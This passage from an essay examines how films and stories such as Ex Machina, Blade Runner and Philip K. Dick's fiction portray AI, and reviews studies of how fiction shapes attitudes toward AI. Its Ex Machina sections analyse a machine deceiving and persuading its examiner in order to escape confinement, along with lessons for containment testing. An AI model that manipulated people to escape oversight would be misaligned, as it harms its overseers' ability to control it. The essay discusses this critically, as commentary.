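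Some philosophers would deny that the second Ava is possible, because they think this kind of planning requires consciousness. They may be right, but they would need an argument that does not rest on her escape. In remarks that Holmes reproduces, Shanahan argues that a machine with human-level intelligence must be aware of the world, but he finds it easy to imagine one doing intellectual work "coldly and without feeling". The capacity to suffer is the kind of consciousness that matters most for rights, and Ava's escape gives little evidence for or against it.

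The escape shows that Ava can persuade somebody, though Nathan made this easier by choosing a lonely man and designing her face to attract him. It also shows how badly he planned the test. Ava can pass only by actually escaping, and Nathan relies on discovering Caleb's plan in time to stop it, but he discovers it a day too late. Anyone who tests whether a machine can persuade a person to release it should make sure that the person is unable to do so. This advice is sound whether or not Ava is conscious, and a viewer can learn it from the film without believing that anything like Ava will exist.

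### Mary and the colour blue

Garland also put a thought experiment into the script. A 2015 review on the website Conscious Entities praised the film's grasp of machine consciousness, "up to and including Mary the Colour Scientist". The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson introduced Mary in 1982. She has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and how people see it. Jackson argued that when she goes outside and sees colour for the first time, she learns what seeing colour is like. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

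Caleb tells Ava this story during one of their sessions and gives it a different moral. He compares a computer to Mary in the room and a human to Mary after she has walked out and seen the blue sky. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Mary is already conscious in the room, where she can see black and white and can be bored. Her story is about a person who lacks one kind of experience, so it cannot show that a computer has no experience at all.

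Philosophers also dispute Jackson's own argument, and he later gave it up. One common reply is that Mary gains an ability when she goes outside, such as recognising blue at a glance, but learns no new fact. If that is right, a machine might gain the same ability once connected to a colour camera.

The story of Mary works better as part of the plot. Ava has never left the house when Caleb tells her about Mary, a woman who gets out of a room. When Ava later walks out among the trees, she is in much the same position as Mary, and the audience cannot know what, if anything, it is like for her.

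Just before Ava leaves the building, she looks over her shoulder and smiles when nobody is there to see her. Garland told AI Podcast that this was the answer to the test, because someone who smiles alone is smiling for herself. Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* describes the worry that a well-designed machine could fake any outward sign of consciousness. The smile is a clever response, because faking needs an audience. But a real examiner who saw the smile would be an audience, and the machine might suspect a hidden camera or smile out of habit. Garland can rule out these explanations because he invented Ava.

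### Fiction as philosophy

Jackson's story about Mary is a very short piece of science fiction, and philosophers use many others like it. In her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2009), the philosopher Susan Schneider uses stories about duplicated people and simulated worlds to introduce old questions about identity and knowledge. Shanahan notes in a footnote that the idea of conscious beings utterly unlike us appears mostly in science fiction, and says this is no reason to dismiss it.

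Shanahan's 2015 paper shows that a story can be useful without being at all likely. It challenges the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way the parts of a physical system influence one another. Tononi concludes that an ordinary computer simulating a human brain would feel nothing, however perfectly it behaved. Shanahan imagines tiny robots replacing Tononi's neurons with digital equivalents without Tononi's knowledge. Afterward, Tononi would behave exactly as before and still insist that he was conscious.

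Shanahan then offers Tononi 10,000 dollars to go through the replacement, undergo torture in his digital state, and have his biological neurons switched back on with all memory of the torture erased. If the theory is right, Tononi would gain the money without anyone suffering. Shanahan bets that even the theory's poorest supporter would refuse. A supporter could answer that people often fear things that cannot hurt them. But the story still makes clear what accepting the theory would commit them to, even though the tiny robots do not exist.

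The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories like this "intuition pumps", because their authors design them to produce a particular gut judgement. He thought some were excellent and others misleading. He advised changing the details one at a time. If changing an irrelevant detail changes the judgement, the judgement probably wasn't about what the author claimed to be testing.

### Changing the details of *Ex Machina*

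The main objection to using films as thought experiments is that the author chooses every detail, including the ones that determine what the audience thinks. Garland told NPR that he wanted to show something that was plainly a machine and then gradually remove the viewer's sense that it was one. Ava's body gives off a pulse rather like a heartbeat, and he used sound with a "slightly nursery" quality to suggest innocence. Viewers who sense a mind behind Ava's face are right, because they are watching a human actress, Alicia Vikander.

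Dennett's method can separate what depends on these choices from what does not. If Ava had no face and talked to Caleb through a speaker on a grey box, many viewers would probably feel less sure that she was conscious, although nothing about her mind would have changed. That would mean at least some of their confidence came from her face. She could still win Caleb over by talking to him. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, write that large language models can already create a strong sense of connection in users who know they are talking to something artificial.

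Shanahan would object that the grey box lacks a body as well as a face. He argued in 2024 that it makes sense to talk about consciousness only in something we can meet in a shared world, where we can watch it move about and interact with objects. The box fails this condition. A film about a faceless robot that moved around Nathan's house would have tested his view better, because the robot would satisfy it.

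Suppose Nathan were kind, sober and polite, had never scrapped an earlier model, and kept Ava locked in because he could not tell whether she was dangerous. Caleb would have much less reason to help her, and far fewer viewers would cheer when she stabs Nathan, even though the evidence about her mind would be the same. The moral problem would also be harder. If Ava were conscious, Nathan would still be holding her prisoner, as Garland's own view of machine rights implies. If she were dangerous, letting her out could get people killed. Garland's Nathan is so unpleasant that viewers can side with Ava without facing this choice. A kind Nathan would make the film a more useful rehearsal for a decision that a well-meaning company might have to make.

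Finally, suppose that Ava took Caleb with her. Her behaviour in their sessions would be the same as in the actual film, so Caleb would have no better evidence that she cared about him, although many viewers would decide that she had all along. She might take him because he could help her with practical tasks such as renting a flat. In the actual film, she might leave him behind out of fear, since he arrived as her examiner and works for her captor's company. The ending affects how much people like her, but it is very weak evidence about whether she feels anything.

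Garland considered a change of this kind. Shanahan told Y Combinator that the script called for a shot near the end showing the world as Ava perceives it, with facial recognition data fluttering over the helicopter pilot. The script described this view as "utterly alien". An early cut contained a rough version, which the filmmakers removed. A few seconds of it might have persuaded audiences that Ava had no mind like theirs. Garland kept her private smile, which he meant as evidence that she did, though he suspects that some people saw it as gloating. He noticed that viewers' reactions depended heavily on what they brought to the film. He saw Ava as a conscious prisoner, but many viewers saw her as an evil robot without empathy.

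The objection therefore defeats any conclusion about Ava's mind or character, but it does less to weaken the film's lessons about testing. Even if Ava were a grey box, or Nathan were kind, or Ava were loyal, a judge's sympathy would still be poor evidence of consciousness, and it would still be a mistake to let the person being persuaded control the doors.

### From thought experiments to real ones

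Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon propose a method they call "science fiction science", in which researchers simulate a technology that does not exist yet, assign volunteers to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. This shows how other people react, while a viewer who imagines a story with different details learns only how she herself reacts. An experiment based on *Ex Machina* could have a few hundred people each talk to a machine that asks them to release it. The researchers would randomly vary whether the machine has a face and whether people hear that its maker is kind or cruel, then compare how many in each group release it.

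This is worth doing early because people have the most power to steer a technology when it is new, which is also when they know least about its effects. Rahwan and colleagues call this problem the Collingridge dilemma. Some researchers already work this way. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made more than 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In earlier surveys, people answering as citizens wanted such cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted the cars to protect their passengers.

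Researchers can also fake abilities that machines lack. In one set-up, volunteers took orders from a robot boss that blinked and moved its neck by itself, while experimenters watched through cameras and controlled everything it said. Some results would surprise anyone who expected people to treat robots as Caleb does. In games where two players do best by cooperating, people cooperated less with a cooperative machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit the machine, as Nathan does in Ex Machina.

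Volunteers in these experiments may be poor at imagining how they would behave in an unfamiliar future. The technology may develop differently from what the experiment assumed, as happened with surveys about using nanotechnology to improve people's minds. Society may also change, as it did when the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that have at least reached a small working prototype and whose effects are moderate and appear quickly. They think AI's most sweeping consequences are very hard to test in this way and advise researchers to study narrower applications. For example, an experiment could measure how often people agree to release a machine, but not what would happen to the world afterwards.

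Fiction can still influence the results of this method. When researchers describe a future technology only in words, volunteers have to imagine the rest, and Rahwan and colleagues warn that some will draw on science fiction they already know. For example, a volunteer who reads about a locked-up machine asking for help may refuse to help because she remembers what happened to Caleb in *Ex Machina*.

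## The case that these stories are about people, not machines

On the third view of these stories, Ava, Roy Batty and Dick's androids represent how people behave, and we can learn no more about AI from them than about pigs from *Animal Farm*. Someone who refuses to help a locked-up machine because she remembers what happened to Caleb has, on this view, misread *Ex Machina* by treating Ava as information about machines. David Peoples, who rewrote the script of *Blade Runner*, told Lofficier and Lofficier in *Detective Future Past* that people who write about the future are looking for "a way to talk about now". If he is right, critics who call Ava a poor model of AI and defenders who use her as a rehearsal are both mistaken about what the film is about.

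### Dick's two essays

Dick set out his own version of this view in an essay and in a speech, *The Android and The Human* (1972), which he gave at a science fiction convention in Vancouver. In *Science-fiction...comes of age*, Walsh (1972) told readers of a local newspaper to expect a contrast between "the authentic person and the reflex machine".

Dick told the convention that he had often written about artificial beings that pass for human, usually with some sinister purpose, but that this theme now seemed obsolete to him. He was more worried about people becoming androids, by which he now meant becoming a means to somebody else's end, with or without their consent. He said this required obedience and, above all, predictability, because a person, like a torch, is useful as a tool only if they respond every time.

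Dick illustrated the difference between androids and humans with a pigeon that inspected parts on an assembly line. It pecked a button to reject each faulty part and got a grain of corn each time. When the corn ran out, it carried on working. Dick said that in the pigeon's place he would have rejected a few good parts when he was hungry, while an android would starve before making an exception. His example of real humanity was a girl he knew who followed a Coca-Cola lorry until it parked, then filled her car with crates from it. She and her friends drank the Coke for weeks, and then she returned the empty bottles for the deposit.

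That theft does not involve empathy. In 1972 Dick mostly praised disobedience, though he also compared the android to the "schizoid" personality, a psychiatric term for someone who lives by thinking and feels very little. Lack of feeling became the main point in *Man, Android and Machine*, written in 1975 and published in 1976. He began with a fear of things that imitate people and defined an android as something made "to deceive us in a cruel way", which excluded honest attempts to build a human being in a laboratory. He then widened the word to cover anyone who does not care what happens to other living creatures, and wrote that a person without empathy is the same as an android built without it.

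This second sense makes "android" a word for behaviour. If indifference to others is what makes an android, it does not matter whether it was born or built, and we have to judge it by what it does. Dick's example was Pris in his novel *We Can Build You*, a woman born in the ordinary way who designs artificial people and has no warmth herself. By the same reasoning, machines can count as human. In *Now Wait for Last Year*, a man asks an automated taxi whether he should leave his sick wife, and it advises him to stay. Dick thought we would gratefully call a machine human if it stopped its work to help us, and that no study of its transistors would show where the humanity was. A contributor to Middletown Public Library's *PKD Panel* (2019) also counts another of Dick's non-humans, a slime mould from Ganymede, as human in this sense.

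The two senses conflict. By the second, being human consists of behaving kindly, but a good deceiver of the first kind would behave kindly too. Dick noticed this later in the essay, where he wrote that a gentle mask can hide a killer, just as a frightening war mask can hide a gentle face, so we have to look into the heart of each. Yet he had just argued that looking inside a machine would not settle the matter. People usually judge each other by watching how somebody behaves over a long time, especially when kindness requires a sacrifice. That is a reasonable method, but Caleb had only a week, which was too short to use it.

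Critics disagree about how literally to take the comparison. N. Katherine Hayles combines the schizoid person and the android into one figure, the "schizoid android". McInnis (2018), in *The Posthuman Vision of Philip K. Dick*, objects that Dick never called schizoid people androids. He reads the android as a figure of speech for cold people, who are Dick's literal subject. He quotes a 1981 interview in which Dick called the word android "a metaphor for people who are physiologically human" but behave in a non-human way.

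The metaphor can harm people who show little emotion. They may still care a great deal about others, and calling them machines makes it easier to mistreat them. Dick knew this when he wrote *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which Deckard's superior worries that certain psychiatric patients would fail the empathy test and that the police would kill them by mistake.

### The Nazi diaries

Dick said that a real person led him to write the novel. He told Paul Sammon, who wrote a history of the making of *Blade Runner*, that he had read the diaries of SS men stationed in Poland while researching *The Man in the High Castle*, his 1962 novel about a world in which Germany and Japan won the war. One man complained that the cries of starving children kept him awake at night. Dick decided that a mind like that was too defective to be called human, and he traced the androids to this thought.

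Other evidence supports part of the story. Dick told Boonstra (1982), in *Philip K. Dick 1928-1982*, that he had done seven years of research in the closed stacks at Berkeley, where he read Gestapo documents reserved for senior police. In Library of America's *Jonathan Lethem on Philip K. Dick*, the novelist describes even the minor Nazi characters in *The Man in the High Castle* as thoroughly researched. But Dick was telling Boonstra about that novel, and he didn't mention a diary or an android. His 1972 speech on androids doesn't mention the diaries either.

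The link between the diary and the androids therefore depends on what Dick remembered many years later, when Hollywood was filming the novel and interviewers asked where it came from. He may well have remembered correctly, but the diary cannot be the origin of his interest in androids, because he had been publishing stories about them since 1953.

### Three stories of deception

In "Impostor" (1953), Earth is at war with aliens, and security officers arrest a man called Spence Olham. They tell him he is a robot carrying a bomb, sent by the aliens to replace the real Olham. He escapes and tries to prove them wrong, but finds the real Olham's body in a wrecked alien ship. When he begins to say that he must be the robot, his words set off the bomb. The aliens have deceived him about what he is. The reader has believed him too, and *Victimized Victimizers* (Barlow, 1991) points out that the reader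 has also been hoping he will survive.

"Second Variety" (also 1953) takes place near the end of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Automated American factories build weapons that redesign themselves, first as small machines and later as wounded soldiers and little boys with teddy bears. An American officer, Major Hendricks, knows that another humanlike model exists but not what it looks like. He trusts a woman named Tasso because she saved his life, which he thinks only a human would do, and sends her to fetch help from a secret base on the Moon. He then sees several more Tassos walking towards him and realizes that she is the unknown model.

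In "The Electric Ant" (1969), a company head named Garson Poole wakes up in hospital after an accident and learns that he is a robot. He opens his chest and finds a punched tape that supplies everything he experiences. He alters the tape to see what will change, and finally cuts it. After he dies, his secretary notices that she can see through her own hands, which suggests that Poole may have been wrong about the world as well as about being human.

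Olham and Poole don't fit Dick's definition of an android as a cruel deceiver, because both sincerely believe they are men. Characters in Dick's fiction repeatedly discover that they are androids, and Reason's *Philip K. Dick's Androids* describes these discoveries as making the android our double as well as our opposite. Olham's old friend Nelson wants to shoot him on the spot. Nelson is right about the bomb, yet for most of the story he seems less human than Olham in the behavioural sense, which Dick spelled out more than twenty years later.

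"Second Variety" is harder to read as a story about cold people. The weapons have one purpose, and nobody can call them off once they have achieved it. Barlow compares them with the robots in another early story, "The Defenders", which can judge the situation for themselves and stop the war that people built them to fight. He holds the makers responsible in both cases. That makes "Second Variety" a story about people, since people ordered the weapons. But reading the machines only as a metaphor misses that the story is also about what can go wrong when a machine improves itself in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

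### How *Blade Runner* reversed the sympathies

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* the people are at risk of becoming androids in Dick's sense. The Deckards own a "mood organ", a device that produces any feeling its user dials. Deckard's wife, Iran, was in an artificially good mood when she noticed how empty their building was and realised that the emptiness did not upset her. She tells him that doctors used to call this a symptom of mental illness, so she searched for a setting that would give her despair and put it on her schedule. McInnis calls her the novel's most extreme case of schizoid behaviour. The scene supports a kinder view just as well, since she is the one who notices the missing feeling and tries to get it back.

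When Deckard tells Luba Luft, the opera singer, that an android doesn't care what happens to another android, she answers that he must be one himself. Later, just before Resch kills her, Deckard buys her a book containing a Munch picture she has been admiring. She remarks that an android would never have done that.

But Dick did not want readers to forgive the androids. Near the end of the novel, Isidore is sheltering three of them, including Pris, who shares only a name with the woman in *We Can Build You*. She cuts the legs off a live spider to see whether it can walk with four. Isidore, who marvels at any living animal, is so distressed that he drowns the spider. Nothing like this happens in the film. Its replicants kill people, including the harmless Sebastian, but Batty grieves for Pris and then saves the man who shot her.

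Hampton Fancher told Lofficier and Lofficier that his plot was originally about a man trying to earn enough for a real goat, and that this was still in the script when Ridley Scott joined. Over several drafts, the theme became that the hero has to kill something for being a machine when it is "less mechanical than he was". Peoples had not read the novel when he took over, and worked from Fancher's script. Scott wanted to keep the animals, but Peoples said they never found a way to make them matter. The treatment of animals is the main evidence against the androids in the book, and without it an audience sees people with four years to live and a policeman paid to shoot them.

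Dick hated an early script. He told Boonstra that it had lost the meaning and kept only a fight between androids and a bounty hunter. He also refused to write a novelisation of the film because the studio wanted it to replace the original novel. His agency thought the novelisation would earn him at least $400,000, while reissuing the original would bring in about $12,500. He liked Peoples's rewrite much better, though part of it still disturbed him. In an interview that McInnis quotes, Dick said the replicants become more human while Deckard becomes less so, until nobody can tell them apart. He called this a tragedy, and valued it as a warning that anyone could be dehumanised.

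Dick told Sammon that he had also discussed the androids with Scott in person. He said they were cruel and heartless and therefore less than human, and was taken aback when Scott replied that he thought of them as "supermen who couldn't fly". Only Dick's account of the exchange is available here. Scott had also not finished the novel. According to AMC's *How Ridley Scott Made Philip K. Dick "Furious" When Filming Blade Runner*, he later admitted letting this slip to Dick, who was "furious" until he saw some footage and loved it. Dick died on 2 March 1982, almost four months before the film opened.

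Scott's replicants fit Dick's theory better than Dick acknowledged. If being human means caring what happens to another living creature, as Dick held, then Batty is human when he pulls Deckard off the beam, regardless of what he is made of. Dick had written about kind machines for years, but he seems to have objected when one of the characters he had written as killers turned out to be kind.

### Replicants as slaves

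In another reading, the androids stand for people who suffer cruelty rather than inflict it. This reading has a basis in the novel, where a television advertisement offers emigrants a made-to-order servant and fondly compares the arrangement to the Southern states before the American Civil War. Sims lists the morality of enslaving such a being as one of the book's subjects. Galvan writes that the fugitive android murdered its master "in assertion of its liberty", which makes the killing sound like a slave's escape.

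The film is more explicit. While Deckard hangs from a beam, Batty tells him that to live in fear is what it is to be a slave. The police captain calls replicants "skin-jobs", and in the narration of the 1982 release Deckard compares him to the policemen who once used a racist slur for Black men. American Cinema Papers instead calls the runaways *gastarbeiters*, German for foreign workers whom a country admits for their labour and expects to leave. The term fits replicants, who may work off-world but not live on Earth.

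The Czech writer Karel Čapek had told much of this story in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed to their lords. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, like replicants, and a factory sells them in huge numbers as cheap workers. They eventually rise up and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do. Čapek wrote the play three years after the Russian Revolution, for audiences who knew about factories, strikes and uprisings but had never heard of a robot and had no reason to fear one. *R.U.R.* is probably the best example to support the view that these stories are about people.

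### Ava as a captive woman

*Ex Machina* resembles the fairy tale of Bluebeard, a rich man who forbids his wife to open the room where he keeps the bodies of his previous wives. Nathan keeps his earlier models in cupboards, and a recording shows one of them asking why he won't let her out and beating on the door until her arms break. Nathan decides what his women look like, sleeps with Kyoko and has made her unable to speak.

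Viewers who see *Ex Machina* as a story about men controlling women have little reason to ask whether Ava is conscious. They also find it easier to understand why she abandons Caleb, who hopes to have her for himself. That does not excuse her leaving him to die, but a desperate human prisoner might do the same.

Critics disagree about whether Garland exposes this kind of control or repeats it. He makes Nathan repellent and shows that Caleb is kind partly out of desire. But he also fills the film with naked young women, and Ava escapes by using the attractions Nathan designed. Her escape doesn't help the other androids. Nathan's discarded models include Black and Asian women, and Kyoko, who has a Japanese name and no lines, dies helping Ava. Ava, who is white, leaves in skin she has taken from the body of an Asian-looking model.

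In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argued that English-speaking countries mostly portray AI as white, in stock photographs, humanlike robots and the voices of virtual assistants as well as in films. They gave three reasons. Designers and film-makers in mostly white societies treat white as the default. Racist thinking has long credited white people with intelligence, professional skill and power, and people expect the same qualities of AI. And a white machine servant lets a white audience imagine a life of leisure from which people of colour have disappeared, even as servants.

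In *Blade Runner*, white actors play Rachael and all the fugitives Deckard hunts, while Asian extras fill the streets behind them. The film gives the experience of slavery, which Americans know mainly from Black history, to characters who look white. A viewer can be moved by Batty's death without thinking about anyone whose ancestors were slaves.

Cave and Dihal were writing about human prejudice, but they also warned that such images could distort people's sense of who stands to gain or lose from real AI. A reading about race or gender can therefore also be relevant to technology.

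### Where the metaphor breaks down

The claim that these stories are only about people relies heavily on what their authors meant, and Dick gives it the strongest support. He used the android as a metaphor, but he was also curious about what actual machines would become. In the 1972 speech he said that computers and electronic systems were coming to life, or nearly so, and suggested that we might understand them by reasoning from our own behaviour. He hedged this by saying that a pistol is built to kill but does not want to. In the 1975 essay he predicted millions of beings that would be part organism and part machine, and stressed that he was "talking about our real world".

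Even if Dick had meant his androids only as a metaphor, he could not have made audiences read them that way. He told several interviewers that androids stand for people without empathy, but *Blade Runner* became famous for a dying android who shows some. Garland had similar trouble with *Ex Machina* viewers who took Ava for an evil robot. Researchers have to measure how often viewers take such stories as information about AI, because an author's essays can't settle that question.

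Slaves want to be free because they are people, so a writer who uses machines as a metaphor for slaves has to give the machines that wish too. Someone who forgets the metaphor may still expect machines to resent their work and rebel. Čapek's ordinary robots, by contrast, want nothing, and they revolt only after a scientist makes some of them more like human beings. The weapons in "Second Variety" are dangerous without resenting anybody. Someone who learned from *Blade Runner* to look for anger would see no warning in either case until it was too late.

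The metaphor also assumes that Ava has a mind, which is what people dispute about real machines. If she stands for a captive woman, Caleb ought to open the door. An engineer deciding what a real system may do can't rely on that conclusion just because it comes from the better reading of *Ex Machina*. She would first need evidence that being locked in can harm her system.

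## How far films change what people believe about AI

Critics who say that *The Terminator* misleads people and defenders who say that *Ex Machina* prepares them both assume that films change their audiences. Bostrom only supposed this, and Yudkowsky relied on his own conversations as evidence. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have tried to measure it, mostly in small studies that are hard to compare. Some researchers asked people what they could picture, others what they expected, and others how they felt about a robot in front of them.

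### Why a story might change a belief

Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation. People reading an article about AI can stop at each claim and look for a reason to doubt it, but a viewer of Ex Machina who is anxious to know whether Caleb will get the doors open is less likely to ask whether a real laboratory would have such locks. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who published a scale for measuring absorption in 2000, found that people who were more absorbed in a story tended to hold beliefs that matched it more closely afterwards.

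Cultivation theory describes a slower process, in which repeated exposure changes beliefs. George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in 1976 that people who watch a lot of television come to think the real world resembles the one on screen, for example in how violent it is. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres, including science fiction. If the theory is right, someone who has watched thirty films about machines revolting may come to expect intelligent machines to revolt, even if no single film affected her much and she found each plot ridiculous.

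These theories need different tests. An effect of transportation should be measurable after a single film. Cultivation takes years, so a study that shows one more robot film to adults who grew up watching them may find no change because the earlier films have already shaped their views.

People also keep fiction and fact partly separate. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which readers answered quiz questions about the real world using statements, some of them false, from a story they had just read. Readers did this less when the story had a fantastic setting than an ordinary one. People do sometimes treat fiction as evidence, as Yudkowsky complained, but they seem somewhat more cautious when its world is obviously invented.

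### An evening with a friendly robot

Appel and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they showed people a whole film. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which three journalists set out to interview a man who is inventing a time machine. The films were almost the same length and had the same IMDb rating, and the students found them equally absorbing. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups afterwards probably came from the film.

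The students then rated how clear an idea they had of robots that help elderly people. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* scored a full point higher on a five-point scale, which is a large effect. When the students answered the same questions online about two weeks later, the gap was still 0.97 points.

It is less clear what the students learned. They rated statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and anyone who had just watched a film about a robot looking after an old man could name some. The researchers did not check whether the students' clearer idea was accurate, and Yudkowsky could fairly reply that it was an idea of a fictional robot.

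*Robot and Frank* had no detectable overall effect on the students' willingness to use such a robot themselves or for their relatives. Viewers were 0.16 points more willing immediately after the film and 0.12 points more willing two weeks later, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With 28 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) at the usual threshold for significance. That would be a remarkably large effect for one film to have on what people are willing to do. The difference in willingness that Appel and colleagues observed was less than 0.2 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference that small, they would have needed about 400 people in each group.

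Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of service robots were more likely to feel that such robots fitted their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. The film could therefore have increased willingness by making the robots easier to understand. However, the study randomized only which film each student watched, not how clearly they understood robots or how well robots fitted their principles, so a student who already liked gadgets might have scored higher on all three measures. Appel and colleagues also suggest that understanding a robot better may make some people less willing to use it, which would help to explain why willingness barely changed overall.

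They acknowledge that a film in which technology is a dangerous product of human arrogance might have had a more negative effect. *Ex Machina* and *Blade Runner* are both such films, but none of the studies described in this section used either. The best experiment on how a film changes attitudes to robots used a gentle comedy about a helpful robot, so it provides little evidence of how Ava affects viewers' attitudes.

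### Meeting a robot after reading about one

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) had 75 people interact with and judge an actual robot, the humanlike Telenoid. Beforehand, some read a short story about the robot, some read a leaflet that gave information without a story, and the rest read nothing. Mara and Appel were testing whether the story would make the robot less eerie. According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the resemblance is close but imperfect and the robots suddenly seem eerie.

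People who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie than those who had read the leaflet did. According to a summary by OnFiction (2015), they also found it more appealing. Without the leaflet group, nobody could tell whether the story had helped or whether any information about the robot would have done the same.

The experiment is good evidence that a story can change an intuition, in this case eeriness, at least for the length of a first meeting. It does not show that people's intuitions became more accurate. Feeling at ease with Telenoid was safe because it was harmless, but Caleb also comes to feel at ease with Ava, and by the end of the week he would have been safer if he had found her eerie.

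These two experiments do not support the common assumption that science fiction frightens people. But both used friendly stories, so they did not test whether frightening stories do.

### Describing AI as if it were a person

Bender and Rehak worry about portrayals that make a program sound responsible for what people do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this concern with written descriptions. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans online to read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, software that suggests what to buy or watch. They edited each text into two versions, writing in one that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and in the other that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them".

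Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. For some questions, they considered an accident, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and said whether the user, the company that built or ran the system, or the AI itself was most responsible. Other questions were about jobs, safety testing, AI's effect on society and whether people might lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test. Of the 815 who remained, 718 had read one of these edited texts.

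The wording made very little difference. Hou and colleagues tested for an effect using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under another. Unlike a p-value, it can provide evidence that there is no effect. When the researchers combined the data on the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. People who had read that the models think did not blame the AI noticeably more, or the company noticeably less.

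This finding counts against the view that a few careless verbs lead the public to excuse companies. It is weaker evidence about films, because *Ex Machina* gives the machine a face and a voice, and its audience spends nearly two hours deciding whether to trust her. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could build up over years of exposure, as cultivation theory predicts.

Another 97 participants read extracts from articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single session could change people's views, and it did change some. Participants took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). Their views about jobs and about who is responsible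 for accidents hardly changed.

The result was inconclusive for the question closest to the films, whether humans might lose control of AI. People can evidently become gloomier about AI in general without clearly becoming more convinced that it will escape human control.

Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people only with their own earlier answers. Some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and changed their answers to fit. The articles were also non-fiction, and people who change their minds after reading a researcher's warning might not do so after watching Roy Batty kill his maker.

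The warnings may also have affected how people wrote. Participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and afterwards they used more language that treated the chatbot as a person. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and they describe a similar value elsewhere as weak. If the effect is real, a frightening text could encourage the language Bender objects to, even when its author avoids it.

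### "Killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using images from films to scare the public. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she reported on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots".

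The label made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons whatever she called them, and nearly 40 per cent strongly opposed them. A survey with 500 people in each group can miss a difference of up to about six percentage points, so the label may have had a slight effect, but not enough to explain why a majority opposed the weapons.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested whether the films themselves had an effect, in an experiment published in 2018 and summarised in Good Authority. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If being reminded of *The Terminator* makes people more hostile to such weapons, those who saw the list first should have been more hostile.

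Overall, people who had seen the list were no more opposed to autonomous weapons than people who had not. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and even more so if they had seen the list first, but this was true only of the most devoted viewers.

Young and Carpenter conclude that killer robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population, but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. They used a list of films to randomly vary who thought about films just before answering, not who had watched any. Someone whose view of military robots was formed years earlier by *The Terminator* would give the same answer whether or not they saw the list. The extra hostility among devoted viewers who saw the list first is better evidence of an effect, but it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance differences are more common.

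Young and Carpenter also asked people to give reasons in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections. This counts against the idea that people oppose the weapons because they have confused them with a film. It doesn't show where the objections first came from, since few people remember that about their opinions. (Carpenter, who also interviewed weapons campaigners for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, was studying a much smaller group with far more influence on policy.)

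### Influence or taste?

Surveys reach more people than experiments and can cover a lifetime of viewing, but they have trouble showing cause and effect. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. Young and Carpenter found that heavy viewers were more hostile to autonomous weapons. Both results may be correct, since a person can support AI in hospitals and oppose it in weapons, but neither shows whether the films influenced these attitudes.

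People choose what they watch, so science fiction viewers can differ from non-viewers in their opinions of AI even if films have no effect on opinion. Suppose a town contains 100 people who love technology and 100 who don't. Of the technology lovers, 80 watch science fiction, and 70 per cent of viewers and non-viewers alike welcome AI. Of the others, 20 watch science fiction, and 30 per cent of viewers and non-viewers alike welcome AI. Across the town, 62 per cent of viewers then welcome AI, compared with 38 per cent of non-viewers.

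The town then has 100 viewers. Of the 80 who love technology, 56 welcome AI, and so do 6 of the other 20, so 62 per cent of viewers welcome it. Among the 100 non-viewers, 14 of the 20 who love technology and 24 of the other 80 welcome AI, or 38 per cent. In a survey, viewers would be 24 percentage points more likely to welcome AI, although no film had changed anybody's mind.

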